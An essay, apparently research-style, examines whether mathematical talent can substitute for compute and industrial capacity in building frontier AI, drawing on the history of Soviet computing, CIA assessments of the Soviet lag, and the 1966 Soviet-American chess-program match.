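# Can Mathematical Talent Substitute for Compute and Industry in Reaching Frontier AI? The Evidence from Soviet Computing

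## What would it mean for talent to replace compute?

The Soviet Union trained some of the best mathematicians of the twentieth century, but it had too few good computers, and its machines fell years behind American ones. Its experience is relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Building these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few countries have, and researchers who can invent better methods, whom many countries could train. Anyone forecasting how many states could build powerful AI has to judge how far the researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

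### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the function and adjusts the parameters to better predict the next token. In post-training, the developer adjusts the parameters further using examples of good answers and trial and error on tasks that a program can score. The developer then runs the finished model for users, which is called inference.

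Every stage uses compute, the amount of calculation available to train, test and run AI models, which depends on the number and speed of chips and how long they run. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's H800 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real training runs achieve perhaps a quarter of that. A thousand H800s would therefore need about 40 days. That is a small run by later standards. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the best-scoring model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times the compute of the best-scoring model from 2022–23.

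Chips are useless without an industrial base, meaning the factories, suppliers, power supply, skilled trades and capital needed to make and run computers in quantity. A developer also needs text, code and other data to train on, and engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one calculation even as some fail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts worldwide capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year.

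Researchers find better methods, such as a new network structure, cleaner data, or a better balance between model size and the amount of text, mostly by trying things out. That takes experiment compute, which is the compute used to test research ideas rather than to do the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their research budgets. The final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of money, and since experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, the final runs' shares of the actual calculation were probably higher. Even so, a published figure for the cost of "training" a model leaves out most of what its developer spent finding out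 how to train it.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same test score as an old one with a tenth of the operations, it is ten times as efficient. By one much-cited estimate, language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where that gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

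Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a leader has 100,000 chips, a follower has 10,000 of the same kind, and both run them for the same number of months, a follower with methods three times as efficient has 30% of the leader's effective compute. It would need methods ten times as efficient to match the leader. The advantage lasts only until the leader learns the same methods, when the follower drops back to 10%. The argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether laboratories with a tenth of the compute can compete, depends on the point that a gain in efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer side more.

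A threefold edge is well within the range that developers have achieved. In a study of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Part of these differences may come from tuning models for exam-like questions, since the study scored models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

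Multiplying the gains from methods and chips treats the two as independent, and Gundlach and colleagues have evidence that they are not. They trained small models with and without the improvements of recent years and found that the improvements that work equally well at any scale added up to less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to have come from changes that help more as compute increases. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the scale of the leading models of 2017, the saving would have been about 77-fold, though that figure is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. If this is right, a team that invents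 the next improvement of this kind will gain less from it than a rival that copies it and has ten times the chips.

### Three claims about talent

People who say that talent can replace compute may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The strongest version of the claim is that a state with far less compute can match or overtake the leader through better ideas alone. Its advantage in efficiency would have to be as large as its shortage of chips, and it would have to keep renewing that advantage as the leader adopted its ideas. Measurements suggest this is difficult. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best 2022–23 model's score to the scale of its training compute, and 88% of the best 2024–25 model's score. Epoch AI adds that the laboratories with the most compute also tend to have the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn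 around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The Epoch AI essay does not rule out an upset after some large breakthrough, and its author acknowledges that the evidence is thin.

A more modest claim is that talent shortens a follower's lag, meaning how long after the leader it reaches the same level of technology. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A follower with 10% of the leader's effective compute is then twelve months behind. If better methods raise that to 30%, the lag falls to about six months. Much of the talent involved is skill at copying. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers can also use distillation, which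 means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models.

The remaining claim concerns a danger threshold, a fixed level of AI capability at which a system could cause severe harm, whether or not it is still at the frontier. Because the level is fixed, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach it. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on their test after a correction for guessing. Between January 2023 and early 2025, the compute behind it fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold over roughly a year and a half. At that pace, a state with a tenth of the chips needed to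 reach a threshold today would reach it in about two years without buying more, provided its researchers could make the new methods work.

It might not even have to train a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities will probably be widely available in less than a year through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because a score of 15% is a low bar and a small model that learned from a larger one benefits from compute that the figures leave out. Small models may also gain dangerous abilities more slowly than they gain the ability to answer exam questions. But this claim could be true even if the claim about reaching the frontier is false, and it matters more for forecasts of how many states could build dangerous systems.

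### Why Soviet mathematics was strong

The supply of young mathematicians began in school. *Mathematics education policy as a high stakes political struggle* (2021) dates the Russian tradition of popular mathematics and olympiads to the 1930s, and specialist mathematical schools came later. At Moscow State University, Andrey Kolmogorov, who did foundational work in probability theory, attracted gifted students for four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, became his student as a teenager in the 1950s and soon settled one of the famous problems David Hilbert posed in 1900.

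The state deserves only some of the credit. *Parallel Worlds* (Gerovitch, 2013) lists the postwar obstacles, which included limits on foreign travel and literature, secrecy rules, an outdated curriculum, and discrimination in admissions and jobs, especially against Jews. Mathematicians responded by creating their own institutions, including evening circles for schoolchildren, correspondence courses, free classes for students rejected by top universities, and open seminars where several generations worked together. Israel Gelfand's seminar, the subject of *Creative Discomfort*, became one of the best known.

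Prestige and modest material needs also drew talent to mathematics and theory. The Americans interviewed for the CIA's *A Study of Soviet Science* (1985) described a country where scientists were highly respected and theorists ranked above experimenters. Theorists also depended less on what the economy could supply. Office space was so short that most of them worked in their apartments and came to the institute once or twice a week, while some laboratories had up to half their staff building and repairing instruments. Gerovitch's *Informal Social Institutions in Soviet Mathematics* also mentions the common view that mathematics attracted talent because the Party interfered with it less than with biology or philosophy, but treats this only as a possible explanation.

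The CIA study drew on nearly 100 American scientists who knew Soviet colleagues or their work. They agreed unanimously that new Soviet doctorates were generally better prepared in analytic mathematics than American ones. These were impressions, but they came from scientists in the rival country. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by the economists Borjas and Doran, counts publications instead. It finds 12,224 Soviet mathematicians active before the collapse, against 29,392 American ones, and about a third as many Soviet papers as American. Between 1992 and 2008, the average Soviet émigré in the United States published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician and received 143 more citations. These 336 émigrés were already more productive than the colleagues who stayed behind, so the figures describe the Soviet elite rather than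 the typical Soviet mathematician.

School contests also suggest that the Soviet Union had strong mathematical talent. The Soviet team placed first in 1964 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly competition for secondary-school pupils, according to the Olympiad's records. One of its members, Yuri Matiyasevich, six years later completed the proof that no general procedure can decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1986, the Soviet and American teams tied for first among 37 countries, the Los Angeles Times' *'Math Wars'* reported.

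### How far the comparison holds

The Soviet record gives a fairly direct test of whether talent reaches the frontier or shortens the lag, because historians can date Soviet machines against American ones. The broad outcome, a large American lead, is not in dispute. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* calls that lead overwhelming by the mid-1960s, and the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) is subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up". The evidence on fixed thresholds is less direct. It consists of particular problems, in physics or weapons design for instance, that Soviet scientists did or did not solve with the computers they had.

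The largest difference between Soviet computing and AI today is that compute is the main input to AI research. Soviet engineers were trying to build computers, but a mathematician could do first-rate work without one. A shortage of compute therefore limits talented researchers more now than it did then, and Soviet pen-and-paper achievements may make a chip-poor state's prospects in AI look better than they are. Another difference helps such a state. A Soviet factory that wanted an American mainframe's abilities had to manufacture a mainframe, whereas a trained model is a file. A state that obtains the file needs only enough chips to run it, and it can rent or smuggle some of those.

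Soviet mathematical talent was also concentrated in particular fields. Borjas and Doran found that between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics, a subject close to machine learning. They were also well behind in computer science, which had to do with equipment. Lawrence Shepp, a Bell Labs mathematician with Soviet contacts, told the two economists that statistics was politically dangerous because it meant massaging sensitive data. So the Soviet Union had many mathematicians, but not especially many in the fields AI draws on most.

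The hardest problem is that Soviet institutions differed from other countries' in much besides compute. The CIA study describes scientists who needed a supervisor's permission each time they used a photocopier, directors who could hold their posts for life, and factory managers who ignored orders to adopt new technology because it threatened their production quotas. The economist Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, blames central control for the Soviet failure to keep up, and contrasts Zelenograd, the planned Soviet centre for microelectronics, with the open experimentation of Silicon Valley. If he is right, the lag in computing is weak evidence about what a better-run country with the same talent and the same shortage of machines could do. Soviet successes are more informative, since people achieved them despite both weak computers and the bureaucracy.

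## How far behind was Soviet computing, and why?

Soviet engineers built their first computers almost as early as Western engineers did. Sergei Lebedev, an electrical engineer, led the group that finished the MESM near Kiev in 1951. It had about 6,000 vacuum tubes and did around 50 operations a second. His next machine, the BESM, began running in Moscow in 1952 and reached about 8,000, making it one of the fastest computers in Europe. By 1985 the CIA judged that the United States led in every field of general-purpose computing, by at least three years in memory chips and more than ten in magnetic storage, and expected the lead to grow.

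The causes of the gap matter as much as its size. Bad management was partly specific to the Soviet Union, but a weak industrial base would hold back any country that has to make its own chips.

### The BESM-6

According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet plants began making digital computers in 1955, at least three years after American ones. The two plants, in Moscow and Penza, had previously made low-quality office machines. Through the 1950s, planners gave the industry only enough resources to meet the needs of scientists and engineers. They did not want large numbers of computers for accounts, statistics and management until the early 1960s. Goodman considers the popular story that Stalin's government suppressed computing something of a myth. But ideologists did fight the use of mathematical methods in economic planning, which discouraged one possible use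 of computers in a planned economy.

Lebedev's Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow developed the BESM-6 in 1964. It ran about 1 million instructions a second. The fastest American computer of that year, the CDC 6600, was roughly three times as fast. Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott (1989), in *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*, write that the BESM-6 brought the country close to world standards for transistor machines. The BESM-6 could hold several programs in memory at once and protect each from the others.

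Sources disagree about how many BESM-6 computers the Moscow plant built. The CIA counted 32 by the end of 1970. Goodman and colleagues give about 200 between 1965 and 1977, and later Russian accounts often give 355, with production lasting into the 1980s. Even the highest figure is small for the main scientific computer of a superpower. The machines also could not run at full capacity, which the CIA attributed to small memories, the lack of magnetic disks, bad tape, and slow, unreliable input and output equipment.

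The BESM-6 was still the backbone of Soviet scientific computing in 1989, a quarter of a century after its design. In 1986, a major conference still had a section on connecting new equipment to it. Users kept it partly because they had programs for it and people who could repair it, and partly because factories had not made enough of anything better.

### The Unified System and Elbrus

In 1964 IBM announced its System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet government reorganised its computer industry the same year, and by the end of the decade planners had settled on copying IBM's design. The CIA wrote in 1971 that they chose it because the 360 had succeeded as a mass-produced machine for business data and because they hoped to use programs written for it, the largest collection in the world. The Soviet bloc named its copies the Unified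 System, or Ryad. A Soviet official whom Goodman cites said the effort involved 70 to 80 research and production enterprises and several hundred thousand people.

Soviet newspapers announced production of Ryad computers in January 1972. The first models reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied, and the second generation, which copied IBM's System/370, was just as late. The ES-1060, planned as the largest model of the first generation, went into production only in 1977, partly because its fast circuits overheated, and ended up in the second generation. Goodman thinks factories may have made only a third of the Ryad machines planned for 1971–75.

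In the 1970s, Lebedev's old institute, under Vsevolod Burtsev, designed the Elbrus-1, which could in principle use up to ten processors. A Soviet brochure gave its speed as 1.5 million operations a second with one processor and 12 million with ten, figures the CIA thought optimistic. Nearly all the machines that American intelligence heard about had a single processor, and the CIA suspected that the institute had no operating system that could manage more than two.

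A faster version, the Elbrus-2, had a planned peak of about 125 million instructions a second. None existed in September 1983, and by 1989 perhaps three or four were in use, alongside 10 to 50 of the Elbrus-1. Goodman and colleagues suspect that many Elbrus sites mainly used a special processor that ran old BESM-6 programs. Cray Research, in the United States, had delivered its first supercomputer, the Cray-1, in 1976.

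### The size of the gap

The CIA measured the lag by comparing when each country first delivered civilian products that did the same job. Its 1985 estimates varied a good deal by component.

| Technology | Soviet lag behind the United States |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
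| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | about 18 years |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 years |

First-delivery dates understate the Soviet lag, because one working machine counts as much as ten thousand. For mainframes, the CIA estimated that quantity, quality and cost added about four years to the lag for ordinary users. Other American analysts, in an estimate that appears in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology in general about five years behind the West, but some vital areas of computing as much as 15 years behind the United States.

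The difference in quantity was larger than the difference in dates. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, against 16,000 in the United States. From 1955 to 1969, the totals were 5,200 and 90,000. The value of Soviet output grew about 21% a year in the late 1960s, slightly faster than that of American output, but from such a low base that this barely mattered. In 1983, companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, which would mean about 60,000 to 600,000.

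The CIA's *The Princeton Collection* (2001) lists a declassified twelve-page memorandum from September 1986, *Total Soviet Computing Power*, which covers the country's whole stock of computers. Any such total depends on guesses about how many machines exist and how fast they run, and the agency's evidence on both was thin. In 1985 its analysts estimated Elbrus production from Soviet scientists' comments and the machine's size, and called their information on microprocessors fragmentary. They took the speeds of the newer Ryad models from published literature, without access to a machine, and thought those figures too high. They also warned that operations per second is a crude measure, since performance depends on the task.

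A rough estimate for scientific computing shows how wide the gap was. Two hundred BESM-6s at 1 million instructions a second, plus about 50 Elbrus-1s with one processor each, come to about 275 million operations a second. Cray Research delivered around 60 supercomputers between 1976 and 1984, each capable of up to about 160 million arithmetic operations a second, for a total of nearly 10 billion. By this estimate, the Soviet machines had about 3% of the Crays' combined speed, before counting any other American computer. The estimate omits some Soviet machines, notably the PS-2000, which had up to 64 small processors working in step and a peak speed of 200 million instructions a second. Geologists used it, but its limited precision and difficult programming made it a poor replacement for general-purpose machines.

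### Why software lagged too

The CIA estimated that the Soviet lag in large software systems was five to ten years, no better than for most hardware, even though software was much easier to copy. The agency estimated that engineers would need one to four years to work out how to copy an American microprocessor, whereas a novice could duplicate a stolen program immediately. This is probably the most relevant part of the Soviet experience for a state that hopes to get its AI by downloading or stealing a trained model.

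The copying itself went well. The CIA believed that by the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978, though not its main operating system for large machines. Two Soviet minicomputers, the SM-3 and SM-4, ran unmodified software from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation.

Getting useful work out of the programs was harder. Goodman wrote in 1979 that the bloc had adapted far fewer of IBM's application programs than its planners had probably hoped. Factories were delivering little more than half of the planned memory, so many installations could not hold the programs. Too few people were trained to adapt them, and much of the software American companies used did not suit Soviet enterprises.

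Soviet users also got little help from manufacturers. The CIA's 1971 memorandum describes factories that left customers to install and repair their own computers. Customers altered the circuits as they did so, and standard programs then stopped working. Even new Ural-2 computers differed from one another, because workers made them mostly by hand. Soviet newspapers printed complaints for years; Goodman cites one from *Izvestiya* in 1975. American manufacturers wanted to sell their customers more machines, so they wrote programming languages and basic programs for them, trained their staff and sent specialists to study their problems.

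Soviet programmers had little chance to learn from one another. Secrecy kept institutes from knowing what others had written, so they duplicated one another's routines. The Academy of Sciences was building a network to connect its institutes, but in the late 1980s the link between Moscow and Novosibirsk ran for about nine hours a day at 2,400 bits a second, Goodman and colleagues report. At that speed, a one-megabyte program would take nearly an hour to send.

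Most of this evidence comes from ordinary users. Goodman points out that the army, the KGB and the Party did not put up with poor service. Outsiders knew very little about how well their computers worked. In 1985 the CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, but might not have had enough experienced programmers with security clearance to finish its military projects on time.

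### From good designs to bad machines

The CIA's 1971 analysts considered the logical design of Soviet computers "rather good". They found the worst problems in mass production and in what happened to the machines after they were built. Much of this was because designers and factories were separate. The Academy of Sciences designed many of the best computers but had no plants, so it depended on industrial ministries to make them. Those ministries depended on the chemical and electronics ministries for materials and parts. The Academy had no authority over any of these ministries. Goodman and colleagues describe designs that called for components nobody could supply, and ministries that had to rework large parts of a machine before they could produce it.

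The ministries also competed with each other. In the early 1980s the Ministry of the Electronics Industry decided to make and sell its own minicomputers. It was the main, and possibly the only, supplier of chips to the ministry that already made most Soviet minicomputers.

Production quotas made things worse, because plant managers let defective computers through to meet their targets and had little reason to offer repairs or training, which did not count towards the plan. Western visitors saw workers assembling computers in batches of about 20, with a lot of hand work and little use of machines that inserted components or tested circuits automatically. One result was the Mir-1, a small scientific computer that cost 50,000 rubles. The CIA thought that a Hewlett-Packard machine costing about $5,000 could do nearly the same job.

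Small production volumes were especially harmful in chipmaking. Making a chip takes many delicate steps, and a manufacturer improves its yield, the share of chips that work, by finding the steps that ruin the others. American companies attributed much of their progress to their huge output, which quickly exposed the faulty steps. A country that made a hundredth or a thousandth as many chips had far fewer chances to learn. Soviet engineers worked around their poor yields by building processors out of several simpler chips, even with technologies for which Western companies found this inefficient. They also divided their small output among about 20 types of microprocessor and many manufacturing processes, which left them even less experience with each.

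Some officials also worried that wide access to computers would weaken their control over information, so fewer people gained first-hand knowledge of the machines.

### The Yerevan memory plant

One purchase shows fairly clearly what happened when foreign suppliers provided the design, equipment and know-how. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores each bit where two sets of wires cross, one of them coated with a thin magnetic film. It cost around a dollar a bit, when most other memories cost pennies or less. But it kept its contents without power and withstood radiation, so American engineers had used it in missiles and spacecraft.

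The Japanese handed over the factory in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, in December 1976, along with enough documentation to build more like it. It was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, more than the company's plants in Japan could make, because the Soviet contract required it. In the first 18 months, according to the CIA, it produced fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5% of the 180 million it would have made at the rated pace. That was less than one megabyte, while a single ES-1060 mainframe could hold up to eight. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the low quality of Soviet base metals and not to the Japanese equipment.

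Weak metallurgy, several steps earlier in the supply chain, held back the plated-wire memory plant that the Soviet Union bought from a Japanese company. Better programmers or a better-designed memory would not have helped. This is only one factory, and the account comes from an American intelligence agency, but its reports describe the same problem elsewhere. In 1971, Western experts found that Soviet printers and tape drives lacked modern metallurgy and precise machining. The purchase also came too late to be worth much, because the Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it delivered the plant.

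### Export controls, purchases and theft

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee, COCOM. In the late 1960s and early 1970s the Soviet Union repeatedly tried to buy complete plants for making integrated circuits, but by 1971 COCOM's controls and separate American ones had blocked these attempts. The CIA thought that even if the purchases went through, Soviet industry would not have a computer suitable for economic data until around 1975. That computer would be a copy of a machine whose production American industry had mastered in 1964.

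Soviet agencies had many other ways to get foreign technology. The CIA listed legal purchases, visits by scientists and students, illegal diversion of goods through third countries, and espionage. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) summarised the agency's warning that these efforts now threatened American security. The agency expected Soviet intelligence's next targets to include computer designs, software and complete processes for making microelectronics. Some of the trade was quite open. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Import Computer Technology* (1985) reported that Roald Sagdeev, who ran the unmanned space programme, had acknowledged that much of the computerized instrumentation in the control room for the VEGA mission to Venus and Halley's comet came from abroad.

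All this acquisition kept the Soviet Union a fairly constant distance behind. Its copies of American microprocessors came out four to seven years after the originals. As chips became denser, they became harder to copy, and experts at a 1986 CIA conference concluded that a crash programme to acquire and copy technology was of limited value. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) records their view that even modest Soviet goals would be at risk without Western technology. They thought this gave the West some leverage, but only if the allies acted together.

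The export controls probably lengthened the lag in chips. The CIA believed that acquiring a complete plant or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while. But the controls are a poor explanation for the lag as a whole. Nobody embargoed the skills needed to make good magnetic tape, line printers or manuals, and the Yerevan plant failed even with everything the Japanese could sell it.

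### Was copying IBM the mistake?

Many Soviet engineers blamed the decision to copy IBM. Lebedev opposed it, and some of his colleagues wanted to work with the British company ICL instead. Designers of his school later described the decision as the point at which the country gave up its own tradition. Their argument has some force, because copying guaranteed a lag: work could not start until the original existed. Ryad never closed its gap of seven to eight years. The programme also took an enormous number of engineers away from other work, and only some of the IBM application programs meant to justify it arrived. The Academy lost the prominence in computer design it had in the 1960s.

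The timing counts against them, however. The CIA described nearly all of the industry's weaknesses in July 1971, before Soviet factories began serial production of Ryad. By then, Soviet output was already about a twentieth of American output, the tape was bad, and factories were ignoring their customers.

Other copiers also did better. Goodman notes that the American company RCA adopted IBM's architecture before the Soviet bloc did, and that Japanese companies had the most success with it. These companies wanted IBM's customers, who could switch suppliers easily if their programs still worked. Soviet factories had no such customers to win, so they had much less reason to make a cheaper machine as good as IBM's.

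Some Soviet engineers were able to pursue their own designs, which they preferred to copying IBM. Lebedev's own institute developed the Elbrus, which did not reach production until 1979, was made in small numbers and lost the confidence of its users. Even its architecture resembled that of an American machine, the Burroughs B6700. Mikhail Kartsev's M-10, which could run more than 5 million operations a second, may for a time have been the most powerful computer in the country, but little more came of it after he died in 1983. The Soviet Union may well have lost some good designs by copying IBM, but it had no shortage of designs.

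### The breakthrough that did not come

The CIA's 1985 assessment was pessimistic about Soviet computing except in optical technology. Soviet researchers appeared to be investing heavily in optical storage and in optical computing, which uses light in place of electrical signals. The agency put the chances of a major breakthrough in such areas at about even, and thought a breakthrough could make up for some Soviet weaknesses in uses such as missile defence and reconnaissance.

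Optical computing is attractive because many beams of light can carry data side by side without wires. But calculation requires one beam to change another, and light beams hardly affect each other. The devices that make them interact give little or no amplification and are hard to align and make small. *Optical Computing*, in the trade magazine Laser Focus World, described a general-purpose optical computer as still elusive.

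No Soviet breakthrough in optical computing followed. In 1989 Goodman and colleagues knew of about a dozen Soviet projects to build fast or parallel computers, and none of those they described was an optical machine. Soviet specialists had also lowered their expectations. In *Optoelectronic Digital Computer System in Residue Arithmetic for Image Processing*, Akayev and Dordoyev expected such machines to be useful for special tasks but not to compete with ordinary electronics in general-purpose computing. The CIA was still interested enough to produce a 24-page report on the subject in November 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

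The agency gave no date for its forecast, and a single outcome does not prove that the odds were wrong. Still, the agency assumed that a discovery could get around the industrial base. Building optical computers outside the laboratory would have required large numbers of lasers, detectors and switching devices, probably from the same factories that were failing to make good chips and disks.

### Institutions, industry or missing machines

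Institutions explain much of the Soviet lag, and weak supporting industries, such as metals, chemicals and precision machinery, explain much of the rest. Central planning also shaped those industries, so the two causes are hard to separate. A shortage of computing power does not seem to have been a major cause. The CIA listed about ten causes, most of which concerned management, secrecy and incentives. The one related to computing power was that the Soviet Union was slow to use computers to design and manufacture new ones, partly because its computers were poor.

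Soviet institutions did better in some fields than in others. American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union led the world in chemical warfare and in some areas of directed-energy research, where a small number of capable institutes could concentrate on one goal. Computing, by contrast, needed millions of identical parts, suppliers in many industries who delivered on time, designs that changed every few years and customers who could complain. The experts at the 1986 conference similarly expected the Soviet Union to do relatively well where a national programme could work, as in telecommunications, and relatively badly in software.

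Success was possible under central planning, even in computing. Bulgaria had the weakest technology of any participant when the Ryad project started. Goodman was surprised to find that the Bulgarians had mastered one of the project's difficult technologies and built a large electronics export industry, possibly with a good deal of Soviet help. Bulgarian factories were making 200-megabyte disk drives about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own.

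Engineers on the most important Soviet projects could also design around bad parts. They put three computers doing the same job on each intercontinental missile, while the American Minuteman carried one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that failed as a result. This worked because a missile needs only a few simple computers. But the agency believed that the computing lag had delayed, weakened or prevented systems that needed very fast computation, such as missile defence.

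Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms might have tested the institutional explanation. According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies*, he picked microelectronics and computers among the technologies that would lead the economic revival. In April 1987 he called supercomputers a top priority, and the government, which had previously funded institutes, began funding some specific projects, including one in Novosibirsk. The economy broke down before the changes could show much. Wolcott's *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993) quotes a Soviet supercomputer engineer from 1991: "Everything has become more difficult now, but it wasn't any easier before."

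## What could Soviet mathematicians do with weaker machines?

Most evidence about Soviet computing reflects both the skill of the people and the quality of the factories, but computer chess separates the two fairly well. Both sides played by the same rules, the scores survive, and historians know which computer each program ran on. Speed was also clearly useful, because a faster machine can examine more moves.

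### The match by telegraph

In 1965 John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", visited the Soviet Union. Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician who ran the computing laboratory at Moscow's Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP), challenged him to a match between chess programs. ITEP was a nuclear research institute, and Kronrod's group had been working on a chess program there since about 1961. Alan Kotok had written the American program as an undergraduate at MIT under McCarthy's direction, and Kronrod thought it was the best in the United States.

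The match began on 22 November 1966 and lasted nine months, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*. The teams telegraphed moves about once a week. Kotok's program ran on an IBM 7090, which Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, rates at 100,000 arithmetic operations a second. The Soviet M-20 was named for its speed of about 20,000, so the American machine was roughly five times as fast. The M-20's memory held 4,096 words, about 24 kilobytes, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *ITEP Chess Program* quotes a programmer's recollection that the whole program fit in it. The Soviet program won two games and drew the other two.

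### Full-width and selective search

A chess program tries moves on an internal board, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers, and scores the positions it reaches, assuming that each side will choose its best move. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, described two ways of doing this. A full-width program examines every legal move to a fixed depth, counted in half-moves (one move by one side). A selective program examines only the moves that look plausible, as people do, so it can look further ahead.

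Kotok's program searched only selected moves. Michael Brudno (2000), in *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, writes that it considered four moves for itself, three replies to each, two moves at each of the next two half-moves, and one at each half-move after that through the eighth. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 lines of play. ITEP's program was full-width, meaning that it considered every legal move. With about 20 legal moves in a typical position, a full search scores 20³ = 8,000 positions at a depth of three half-moves and 20⁵ = 3.2 million at five, or 400 times as many.

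A mathematical technique called alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program do a full-width search with much less computation. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers another move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen. It can reject that move without checking the other replies, because the move is already worse than the first one. The program still makes the same final choice as if it had examined everything. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, credits the first thorough treatment to a 1963 paper by Alexander Brudno, a friend of Kronrod's, although McCarthy's group at MIT had the idea too.

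Marsland also gives a formula for the most work alpha-beta can save. With W moves in each position and a depth of D, the program must score at least W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 final positions, where the brackets mean rounding up and down. For 20 moves and a depth of five, that is 8,000 + 400 − 1 = 8,399 positions instead of 3.2 million. In the ideal case, alpha-beta therefore gave the same speedup as a computer about 380 times as fast. Real programs saved less, because the ideal requires trying the best move first in every position.

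In two of the games the Soviet team set the depth to three half-moves. Kotok's program stood worse in both, but they were drawn because the teams had agreed to call a game a draw if nobody had forced mate by move 40, since neither program could play endgames. In the other two games, the Soviet program searched to five half-moves, deep enough to exploit mistakes it had missed at three. In one of these it attacked Black's last knight on five consecutive moves, captured it, and gave mate on move 19. Kotok's program made such mistakes because its rule for picking plausible moves discarded good ones. Mikhail Botvinnik, the former world champion, said it "threw out the baby with the bath water".

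The result is weaker evidence for talent over hardware than the difference in speed suggests. Kotok's program dated from 1962 and, by Michael Brudno's account, did not use alpha-beta. By 1967 MIT had a much better program, Mac Hack Six, which Marsland calls superior to all its predecessors. The slow pace of play also made the difference in speed matter less. A machine that takes five times as long to choose a move is at no disadvantage when the move is due next week, and a program that examines 48 lines gains little from a faster machine. Under a tournament clock, the M-20 might have had to search only three half-moves deep in every game, and at that depth it only drew.

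### Kronrod loses his laboratory

ITEP used its M-20 for nuclear physics, and its physicists thought Kronrod was wasting precious machine time on games. He had decided years earlier that the real goal was to teach computers to think and that calculation was not their main use, according to a memoir by two friends quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alexander Kronrod*.

In 1968 Kronrod signed a letter defending Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a mathematician and logician whom the authorities had put in a psychiatric hospital for his anti-Communist views. The Communist Party reprimanded Kronrod, and ITEP dismissed him. According to the biography *Alexander Semenovich Kronrod* on MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics site, the reprimand was an excuse and the quarrel over computer time was the real reason. He also lost his professorship at a Moscow teaching institute. ITEP broke up the laboratory, and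 most of its members moved to the Institute of Control Sciences under Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the chess programmers. Kronrod later ran a laboratory at a patent institute and then one that processed data from exploratory wells.

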